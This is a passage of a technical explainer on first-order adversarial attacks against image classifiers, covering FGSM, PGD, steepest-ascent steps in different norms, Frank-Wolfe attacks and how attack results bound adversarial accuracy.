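# First-order adversarial attacks: the families that contain FGSM and PGD, and what one step or many steps tell us about a model's adversarial accuracy

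## Adversarial accuracy and the attacks that estimate it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the standard case, changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can turn a right label into a wrong one, even though the change is hard for a person to see. Researchers usually measure how well a model resists such changes by attacking it and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly. Many of these attacks are first-order, meaning they use only the model's loss and the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The two standard ones are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many.

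A classifier is a function f that maps an input x, here a list of pixel values, to one of several labels. A neural network computes a score for each label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. The loss L(x, y) is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. The attack uses the input gradient g = ∇ₓL(x, y), a list as long as x whose i-th entry is the rate at which the loss changes as pixel i gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries at once.

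### The worst case over an allowed set

A claim of robustness has no content until someone states what the attacker may do. That statement is the threat model, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the attacks treated here the goal is any wrong label at all. The attacker knows everything about the model, weights included, on the old principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. The capability is a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. For images the common choice is the maximum norm ‖d‖∞, the largest absolute entry of the change d, so the attacker may move every pixel at once but none of them by more than ε. (Some papers let pixel values run from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. A budget of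 8 on the first scale is 8/255 on the second.)

Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is narrow and matches real attackers poorly. They defend it because it is well defined, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models.

Write S(x) for the allowed set, which contains every valid image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. For a test set of n inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, adversarial accuracy is

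A(ε) = (1/n) · (number of i such that f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)).

An input counts toward A(ε) only if the model classifies every point in S(xᵢ) correctly. Many papers call A(ε) robust accuracy, but the term is ambiguous. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, defines robust accuracy as the share of test samples classified correctly under adversarial attacks, which in practice means the attacks that someone ran. That share is an estimate of A(ε) and can be far from the true value.

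### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Computing A(ε) exactly requires proving, for each robust input x, that S(x) contains no error. Checking every point is infeasible. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the box S(x) has up to 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and errors can also lie elsewhere in the box. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), and *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) gives this as the reason exact methods scale poorly to large networks.

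Exact methods do work on small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turned the question "does S(x) contain an error?" into an optimization problem with one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit that could be either on or off somewhere in S(x). In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. One of the paper's MNIST networks had 4,804 units, of which only about 121 were undetermined for an average image at ε = 0.1, and the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors. A second network with the same architecture but a different training method took almost forty times as long per image, and a limit of twenty minutes per image left about 3% of the test set undecided. Verifiers have improved since then, but the field still competes on scale and speed, the two criteria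 of the yearly contest reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

An attack is an alternative that takes less computation. It searches S(x) and returns a single point a(x). If f(a(x)) ≠ y, then a(x) proves that x is not robust. If f(a(x)) = y, x may still not be robust, because the attack may have missed an error elsewhere in S(x). Every robust input survives the attack, meaning that f still classifies it correctly at a(x). The share of inputs that survive is therefore an upper bound on A(ε), however weak the attack, provided that a(x) lies in S(x). Running two attacks and counting an input as robust only if it survives both gives a bound at least as tight as the bound from either attack alone.

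Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain how this differs from ordinary testing in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Accuracy on a random sample of clean inputs is an unbiased estimate, but accuracy under attack can only overestimate adversarial accuracy, and a larger test set does not remove this bias. The size of the overestimate depends on the model at least as much as on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy at ε = 8 under the original evaluation but less than 10% under Uesato and colleagues' own attack. For a network trained on PGD examples, the tightest bound they could report was "below 47%", the same as in the original evaluation.

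Certified accuracy, the share of inputs with a proof of robustness, is a lower bound on A(ε). A certifier computes a region that contains every output the network can produce over S(x), and usually many outputs it can't. If no output in the region gives a wrong label, the input is provably robust. If one does, the input may still be robust, because the network may never produce that output. Accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy, so finding that it is would mean the code has a bug. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy at every budget.

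The table uses results from Tjeng and colleagues to compare all three numbers for four MNIST networks that share one small architecture but were trained at different budgets. Its accuracies are converted from the reported error rates. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| ε | No attack | Certified (lower bound) | Exact | Under PGD (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
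| 0.2 | 95.8% | 82.5% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| 0.3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% | 37.5% | 51.0% | 60.8% |

PGD is the closer of the two bounds in every row, but its error grows from 0.3 points to almost 10. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD nearly always succeeds when the closest misclassified input is well within ε, and that its success rate drops sharply as the distance to that input approaches ε. These networks are small and were trained with an unusual method, so the percentages do not carry over to other networks, but the link between distance and success is more likely to.

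### FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g), with g = ∇ₓL(x, y).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient, however small, moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss is linear in x, this is the best possible move under a maximum-norm budget, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised one standard network's error rate to 89.4%.

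A real loss surface bends, and the gradient at x may be a poor guide at the edge of the box. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

Here t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Clip moves each pixel to the nearest value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. They used α = 1 and chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb, which gives ten steps at ε = 8. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this method beat the single-step attack when ε was below 48 but stopped improving at larger values.

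PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is nearly the same algorithm:

x₀ = a random point of S(x), and xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ) for t = 0, …, T − 1.

T is the number of steps and Π is the projection onto S(x), which moves any point outside the allowed set to the closest point inside it. The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. The projection allows many steps while keeping the total change within ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, so without a projection a pixel could drift by 40. In the maximum norm, the projection is the clipping described above: if a pixel began at 100 and has reached 107, the next step would take it to 109, and Π puts it at 108. For other norms the projection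 takes more work.

The random start is the main difference from the basic iterative method. It moves the attack away from x, where the gradient can be misleading, and makes restarts worthwhile because each one begins at a different point. Tjeng and colleagues describe the effect in terms of basins, which are regions from which the steps lead to an error. A run succeeds exactly when it starts in one of these regions. If they fill a share p of S(x), then R independent restarts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴿ. With p = 0.1 and ten restarts, this probability is about 35%, so roughly a third of such inputs would still appear robust.

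Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values lay close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, though they allowed that isolated ones might exist.

### What a single gradient predicts

How much damage should one expect from one step? Near x the loss is approximately L(x, y) + gᵀd for a small change d, where gᵀd is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The answer then depends on how large gᵀd can get within the budget, and the dual norm measures this. For a given norm ‖·‖, the dual norm of g is

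‖g‖\* = the largest value of gᵀv over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Suppose an input has two pixels and g = (3, −1). In the maximum norm, each entry of v can be anything from −1 to 1, so the best choice is v = (1, −1) and the dual norm is 3 + 1 = 4, the sum of the absolute values. If the budget limits the Euclidean length instead, the best v points along g and the dual norm is √10, about 3.16. If it limits the sum of absolute changes, the best choice is v = (1, 0), which changes only the first pixel, and the dual norm is 3. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖\*, which is 0.4 in the maximum norm with ε = 0.1.

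For a linear classifier, the same quantity gives adversarial accuracy exactly. Logistic regression scores an input by wᵀx + b and uses the sign to choose between two labels. An attacker with a maximum-norm budget of ε can move the score toward the wrong label by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM achieves this maximum, so an input is robust only if its score is on the correct side of zero by more than that amount. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Since no attack within that budget does better than FGSM on a linear model, the model's adversarial accuracy was about 1%. Tiny changes do so much harm because the sum of the absolute weights grows with the number of pixels, while the budget per pixel stays the same.

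### The price of an estimate

A natural measure of an attack's compute is the number of gradients it computes per input, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. FGSM computes one. PGD with T steps and R restarts computes T × R, so 50 steps and 10 restarts take 500 gradients per input, or five million for a test set of 10,000 images. This count leaves out the extra forward passes that check the label, and an evaluator can reduce the total by dropping each input once an attack on it succeeds, but it is good enough for comparing attacks.

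Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of the extra gradients on two networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means that their training images were PGD examples.

| Data set | Attack | Gradients per input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | none | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
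| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | none | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

Within each data set, every figure under attack is an upper bound on the same unknown adversarial accuracy, so the lowest figure is the best estimate. FGSM overstates adversarial accuracy by at least 6.3 points on MNIST and at least 10.3 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST rows show no sign that the decline has ended at 2,000 gradients, and restarts kept finding new errors even though the loss values were tightly clustered. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of published models, reports accuracies between 27% and 64% for the robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8 under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of strong attacks. An error of ten points could therefore reorder much of the ranking.

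The sign step, the projection and the fixed step size are all choices, and changing them gives other attacks. Which larger families contain FGSM and PGD, and what do their other members do differently? An evaluator who stops at one gradient instead of 500 (see the table above) also accepts some error in the estimate. How large is that error, and for which models is it small enough to accept?

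## Steepest ascent in a chosen norm

FGSM solves a simplified version of the attacker's problem exactly. The real problem is to maximize L(x + d, y) over every change d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, and it is hard because the loss bends. The simplified version replaces the loss with its linear approximation at x:

maximize L(x, y) + gᵀd over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The first-order gain gᵀd is easy to maximize in any of the usual norms. With d = εv and ‖v‖ ≤ 1, the gain is at most ε‖g‖\*, by the definition of the dual norm. (This bound is also the Frank-Wolfe gap at x, which matters for the Frank-Wolfe attacks below.) The v that reaches the bound is the steepest ascent direction, and the attack moves the input by εv. A different norm gives a different v, and so a different attack.

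Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, carried out this derivation for a range of norms to develop a training method rather than an attack. Training against the linearized worst case amounts to adding ε‖g‖\* to the loss, which pushes the network toward small input gradients. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) similarly shows that training on an even mix of clean and attacked images adds half that amount, up to an error that shrinks faster than ε.

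### The moves for three norms

When the maximum norm of d is limited to ε, gᵀd is at most Σ|gᵢ||dᵢ|, which is at most ε Σ|gᵢ|. Reaching this bound requires every pixel with a nonzero gradient to move by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in FGSM.

For the Euclidean norm, gᵀd ≤ ‖g‖₂‖d‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when d points along g. The best move is therefore d = εg/‖g‖₂, the step used by the fast gradient method. For the sum norm, gᵀd is at most the largest |gᵢ| times the sum of the |dᵢ|, so the best move puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) lists the three moves and assumes that only one pixel has the largest |gᵢ|. If two pixels tie, any split of the budget between them gives the same gain.

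One formula covers these cases and everything between them. The p-norm of d is the p-th root of the sum of the |dᵢ|ᵖ. Let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The steepest ascent direction then has the entries

vᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

The exponent q − 1 sets how strongly the move depends on the sizes of the gradient's entries. In the maximum norm, q is 1 and the exponent is 0, so only the signs of the entries matter. In the Euclidean norm the exponent is 1, so the move is proportional to the gradient. For p = 3 the exponent is ½, and the gradient g = (3, −1) gives v ≈ (0.94, −0.54), whose direction lies between those of the Euclidean move (0.95, −0.32) and the sign vector (1, −1). As p falls toward 1, the exponent grows without limit and the move concentrates on the entry with the largest absolute value.

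The names of these attacks are not used consistently. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, trace the name "fast gradient method" to later work that dropped the word "sign" when extending the method to other norms. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used software library, uses the name FGSM for all three versions. An accuracy "under FGSM" therefore means little unless the norm is also given.

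If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no pixel can change by more than 1, so an attack with a larger sum-norm budget must spread it over several pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes an attack that takes the pixels in decreasing order of |gᵢ| and pushes each one to its minimum or maximum. The paper sets the budget in each norm to the size of a change that moves all n pixels by ε, which is ε√n in the Euclidean norm and εn in the sum norm. For an MNIST image at ε = 0.1, these budgets are 2.8 and 78.4, and the second is enough to take 78 pixels from black to white. Both budgets allow every change in the maximum-norm box, so a model's adversarial accuracy under either one can't exceed its adversarial accuracy under the box.

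### Repetition, projection and a random start

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, extend PGD to any p-norm by putting v(xₜ), the steepest ascent direction at the current point, in place of the sign vector:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + αv(xₜ) ).

The allowed set S(x) is now the ball of radius ε in the chosen norm, but Π still maps to the nearest point in Euclidean distance. For a Euclidean ball, Π shortens any change longer than ε to length ε. For the sum norm, if the total exceeds ε, Π lowers every |dᵢ| by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total is ε. For example, with a budget of 2, a change of (3, 1) becomes (2, 0). Implementations then clip each pixel to the valid brightness range. This keeps the change within the budget because the original image is valid, so clipping can only move pixels closer to it.

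The named attacks differ in four settings.

| Attack | Norm | Start | Steps T | Step size α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | maximum | x | 1 | ε |
| Fast gradient method | Euclidean | x | 1 | ε |
| One-coordinate step | sum | x | 1 | ε |
| Basic iterative method (iterative FGSM) | maximum | x | many | below ε |
| PGD | maximum | random | many | below ε |
| Euclidean PGD | Euclidean | random | many | up to ε |

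The step size needs little tuning because v always has length 1 in the chosen norm. A step along the raw gradient would be tiny for images the network classifies confidently and huge for some others. Mądry and colleagues say they use sign steps for this reason.

The attacks in the multistep rows differ from those in the one-step rows because they recompute the gradient at each step. Some papers accidentally obscure this difference. The text of *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes clear that its iterative attack uses the gradient at the current point, but the update formula has the gradient at the original x. Taken literally, the formula would move the input in a straight line to the FGSM point and keep it there.

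### Where one step is exact

A linear model with two labels has the score 3x₁ − x₂ + b. For an input whose true label is positive, the margin equals the score, and the model misclassifies the input when the margin is below zero. The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the loss gradient is a negative multiple of the weights (3, −1) at every point. The sign step is ε(−1, 1), which lowers the margin by 3ε + ε = 4ε. The Euclidean step is −ε(3, −1)/√10, which lowers the margin by 10ε/√10, about 3.16ε.

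A second step cannot improve on the sign step or the Euclidean step, because the gradient has the same direction at every input. With ε = 0.1 and a margin of 0.35, the sign step reduces the margin to −0.05 and the Euclidean step reduces it to 0.034. Both results are exact, so the input is robust in the Euclidean norm but not in the maximum norm. Javanmard and Mehrabi use this exactness to train linear classifiers against Euclidean perturbations without running an attack. They subtract ε‖w‖₂ from each margin, where w is the weight vector, and train on the result.

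We can also solve for the smallest budget that causes an error, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. In this example, it is 0.35/4 = 0.0875 in the maximum norm and 0.35/3.16 = 0.11 in the Euclidean norm. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) derives the same ratio as a first-order estimate for classifiers in general, with the gradient of the margin in place of the weights.

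With three labels, FGSM can miss an adversarial example even if the model is linear. Suppose a change d raises rival label A's score, relative to the true label's, by 3d₁ − 2d₂, and rival B's by −2d₁ + 3d₂. Both rivals start 3ε behind, so they are equally likely and the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to (1, 1). FGSM therefore chooses d = (ε, ε), which raises each rival by only ε and leaves the predicted label unchanged. Choosing d = (ε, −ε) would have raised A by 5ε and put it ahead. The underlying problem, as Goodfellow and colleagues noticed, is that usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every class. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) avoids this by computing the smallest perturbation for each rival label separately, which is exact for a linear model but takes more gradients as the number of labels grows.

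With some losses, repeated steps help against a linear model too. Roth and colleagues analyse attacks that maximize the distance between the network's scores at x and at x + d. Suppose the scores change by (2d₁, d₂). The gradient of the distance is then proportional to (4d₁, d₂). If each step is long enough to make the previous d negligible, it multiplies the ratio d₁/d₂ by four, and the attack turns toward the first pixel, to which the scores are most sensitive. This is the power method, a standard way of finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. The attack needs a random start because the distance is zero at x itself and gives no direction there.

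### How far one step can fall short

For a nonlinear loss, the error of one step depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient is β-Lipschitz on the allowed set, meaning that for any two points in the set, the difference between their gradients, measured in the dual norm, is at most β times the distance between the points in the original norm.

Follow the straight line from x to x + d. At a fraction s of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most βs‖d‖, so the slope along the line differs from its predicted value by at most βs‖d‖². Adding this up from s = 0 to s = 1 gives ½β‖d‖², which is at most ½βε². This bounds the error of the linear approximation for every allowed d, and so

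- the true maximum is at most L(x, y) + ε‖g‖\* + ½βε²;
- the loss after one full steepest ascent step is at least L(x, y) + ε‖g‖\* − ½βε².

One step therefore falls short of the true maximum by at most βε². *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves the same rate, without the constant, for the sign step and the Euclidean step. Halving the budget quarters the bound but only halves the predicted gain ε‖g‖\*, so a single gradient becomes more reliable as the budget shrinks. When βε/‖g‖\* is far below 1, one step captures nearly all of the available rise. Mądry and colleagues saw this in practice at small budgets, where FGSM often found adversarial examples close to those that PGD found.

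I would not expect anyone to certify a real network this way, though.

 

The bound explains when one step should work, but it rarely yields a number because β is hard to find. β is a worst case over the whole allowed set, so finding it requires a difficult search. In the maximum norm, it can be as large as the sum of the absolute values of all second derivatives, and for an MNIST image there are 784² of these, more than 600,000. ReLU networks have no finite β across points where a unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps.

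### An error that FGSM misses

Two pixels are enough to show the failure. Let u and v be their changes, each between −1 and 1, let the loss be

u + 0.2v − 0.8uv,

and let the model err when the loss exceeds 1.1. The gradient is (1 − 0.8v, 0.2 − 0.8u), which at the start (0, 0) equals (1, 0.2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.2 there, enough for an error, but the product term takes away 0.8 and the actual loss is 0.4. An evaluator would count the input as robust.

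PGD from the same start, with steps of 0.5, goes elsewhere.

| Step | (u, v) | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | (0.6, −0.2) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (1, −0.6) |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 1.3 | (1.4, −0.6) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1.6 | (1.8, −0.6) |

PGD's first step moves v in the same wrong direction as FGSM, but not as far. Once u passes 0.25, the second entry of the gradient turns negative and PGD reverses the direction of v. It finds an error at the third step and reaches the true maximum, 1.6, at the fourth. FGSM's shortfall is 1.2, which is within the bound βε² = 1.6, since β = 1.6 and ε = 1.

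A smaller step in FGSM's direction would not have helped, since the loss along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) never exceeds 0.45. The FGSM variant in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* that tries a growing series of budgets would therefore also miss this error. If the box ran only from −0.25 to 0.25, however, FGSM would land on the true maximum within it.

### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

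In the two-pixel example, PGD finds an error within six steps from any starting point in the box, because the gradient always pushes u up and, once u is large, always pushes v down. Mądry and colleagues proposed that something similar holds for real networks. Based on their conjecture about the maxima, they called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order approaches, meaning that a network that resists PGD should resist every attack that uses only gradients.

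Their main evidence is that the losses from 100,000 restarts clustered. They saw this on five images from each data set, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The runs found different maxima, about as far apart as random points of the box, with angles near 90° between them, and the loss dipped along the line from one to another. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at x. No one-step attack from x could have found those, because a steepest ascent step always has the positive inner product ε‖g‖\* with that gradient.

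This is good evidence about PGD's typical result and much weaker evidence about the worst case. If the starting points that lead to a far higher loss filled more than about 0.003% of the box, 100,000 runs would have had at least a 95% chance of hitting one. But in 784 dimensions, even a wide region can fill a much smaller share than that. A box 98% as wide as S(x) in every direction fills only about a ten-millionth of its volume. Every run also used the same loss and step rule, so the restarts could not reveal a weakness caused by those choices.

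Inputs with similar losses can also receive different labels. In the two-pixel example, losses of 1.05 and 1.15 fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For inputs this close to an error, a small improvement in the attack can be enough to cause one, which is why restarts kept lowering the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network even though its losses clustered.

Mądry and colleagues also tried other first-order attacks on the same networks. An attack using a loss from Carlini and Wagner, which compares the scores directly, left 94.0% accuracy on MNIST after 40 steps, against 93.2% for PGD. On CIFAR-10 it left 46.8% after 30 steps, against 45.8% for PGD after 20. But a targeted attack, which pushes the input toward a chosen wrong label, left 92.7% on MNIST with 40 steps and one start, half a point below PGD with the same settings. PGD therefore missed errors on about 50 test images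 at that length. The differences are small enough to support the conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order attack as a rule of thumb for these networks. They don't justify treating accuracy under PGD as adversarial accuracy, and later work, including *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), found errors that the standard attacks miss.

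### A new attack from a new geometry

Nothing in the derivation requires a p-norm. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, replace the box with an ellipsoid, the set of changes with dᵀMd ≤ ε² for a positive definite matrix M. The steepest ascent direction in this geometry is

v = M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

and the predicted gain is ε√(gᵀM⁻¹g). If M is the identity, this is the Euclidean step. Let M instead charge four times as much for a squared change of the first pixel as for one of the second. The gradient (3, −1) then gives v ≈ (0.42, −0.55), so the second pixel moves further even though its gradient is three times smaller.

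Kouni and colleagues build M from a Gabor frame, a collection of short wave patterns that each have a position and a frequency. The patterns overlap, and there are more of them than are needed to represent an image. With the paper's settings, there are twice as many as there are pixels along each side. They measure a change by computing how strongly each pattern occurs in it and taking a weighted sum of the squared strengths. Patterns that largely repeat others get smaller weights so that they do not dominate the budget. The attack then runs 20 steps of PGD in this geometry.

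The main experiment tests transfer, where the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another. The baselines, both with a maximum-norm budget, are AutoAttack and a Fourier version of PGD that alters the image's frequencies before computing the gradient. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public collection of models with defences. The table gives the average share of perturbed images that fool the other models.

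| Models | ε | Frame-based PGD | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 4/255 | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| | 8/255 | 75.4% | 44.0% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, robust | 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| | 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 8/255 | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| | 16/255 | 96.9% | 89.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
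| | 16/255 | 83.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

The gaps are large, but the attacks are limited to different sets of perturbations. Kouni and colleagues scale the ellipsoid to have the same volume as the maximum-norm box, which is only a rough way to make the comparison fair. The simplest example is a Euclidean ball for one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image. The ball with the same volume as the box has a radius of about 15.5ε, so at ε = 8/255 a single pixel can change by almost half the brightness range. If the gradient is concentrated on one pixel, the predicted gain in the ball is 15.5 times that in the box. If all the gradient's entries have the same size, the box gives about twice the gain of the ball. The frame-based ellipsoid has different proportions, but the same problem applies. Oddly, doubling the budget hardly changes the frame-based results, and even lowers one of them, while the baselines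 mostly improve. The budget does not seem to limit the frame-based attack at these sizes.

For estimating adversarial accuracy, success on the attacked model matters more than transfer. Kouni and colleagues report success rates on the attacked model almost identical to AutoAttack's, with far fewer gradient computations. Since the ellipsoid contains perturbations outside the box, these rates give an upper bound on adversarial accuracy under the ellipsoid threat model but not under the usual box. The paper also describes the perturbation after the last step as the solution of the maximization problem, but its proofs cover the ascent direction and the projection, and don't guarantee that PGD reaches the maximum of a nonlinear loss.

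The new geometry also makes the projection harder, because clipping no longer works. The attack projects a point d outside the ellipsoid to (I + 2λM)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, and must search for the λ that puts the result on the surface. The search takes little compute, but solving the linear systems adds a moderate amount of computation to every step compared with Fourier PGD.

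## Frank-Wolfe attacks

Unlike PGD, the Frank-Wolfe method needs no projections, even when the constraint set is an ellipsoid. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published it in 1956 for quadratic programming. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) turned it into a family of attacks that includes FGSM as a one-step member.

### A step toward the best point of the allowed set

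Each step begins with a linear oracle, a routine that returns the point of the allowed set with the largest inner product with the current gradient. Write gₜ for the gradient at xₜ and sₜ for the point that the oracle returns. The attack then moves a fraction γₜ of the way toward sₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γₜ(sₜ − xₜ), with γₜ between 0 and 1.

The new point lies on the line segment between two points of the allowed set. Balls and ellipsoids are convex, meaning they contain the whole segment between any two of their points, so the new point needs no projection.

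The oracle solves the same problem as the steepest ascent step, so sₜ = x + εv(xₜ), where v(xₜ) is the steepest ascent direction. In the maximum norm, sₜ is a corner of the box. For Kouni and colleagues' ellipsoid, the oracle solves one linear system without searching for λ. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) applies the same update to allowed sets that give the perturbation a chosen structure.

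If the attack starts at the clean input and γ₀ = 1, the first step lands on s₀ = x + ε · sign(g), which is the FGSM point. (A random start is less useful here than in PGD. A first step with γ₀ = 1 discards the starting point and keeps only the signs of the gradient there.)

Later steps differ from PGD in how far each pixel moves. Let dₜ = xₜ − x be the perturbation so far. In the maximum norm the update becomes

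dₜ₊₁ = (1 − γₜ)dₜ + γₜε · sign(gₜ),

while PGD with α = γₜε adds the same sign step to the full dₜ and clips the result. The Frank-Wolfe step therefore also pulls the image back toward the original. Suppose ε = 1, two pixels have changed by 0.2 and −0.9, and the gradient is positive for both. With γ = 0.5, Frank-Wolfe moves each pixel half of its remaining distance to 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.05. PGD with α = 0.5 moves both by the same amount, to 0.7 and −0.4.

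Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, write the final perturbation as ε times a weighted average of the sign vectors from every step. With the common schedule γₜ = 2/(t + 2), the first three values of γₜ are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so after three steps the sign vectors have weights 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

*Riemannian Dueling Optimization* (2026) notes that an arbitrarily small error in the gradient can make the oracle return a completely different point, whereas a projected step along the normalized gradient changes by no more than the step size times the error. PGD with sign steps lacks this stability. If a gradient entry changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, PGD's step for that pixel changes by up to 2α and the Frank-Wolfe step by 2γε. Chen and colleagues use momentum to make the oracle more stable, giving it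 a running average of past gradients instead of the latest one.

### The Frank-Wolfe gap

The oracle also provides a measure of how much the linear approximation at xₜ still promises. This is the Frank-Wolfe gap,

G(xₜ) = the largest value of gₜᵀ(s − xₜ) over all s in the allowed set.

It is never negative, since s = xₜ gives zero. For the maximum-norm ball, write s − xₜ as (s − x) − dₜ. The largest value of gₜᵀ(s − x) is ε‖gₜ‖₁, where ‖gₜ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries, and so

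G(xₜ) = ε‖gₜ‖₁ − gₜᵀdₜ.

At the clean input, dₜ is zero and the gap equals the gain predicted for the FGSM step. In general, the gap is the sum over pixels of |gᵢ| times the distance from pixel i to the bound its gradient points to. An evaluator can also compute the gap for PGD, since the calculation uses only the current gradient and perturbation.

PGD pushed the two-pixel loss u + 0.2v − 0.8uv past the error threshold of 1.1 in three steps. The same loss illustrates both the update and the gap.

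| Step | (u, v) | Loss | Corner from the oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.2 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | (1, −1) | 1.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1/3) | 1.2 | (1, −1) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1, −2/3) | 1.4 | (1, −1) | 0.2 |

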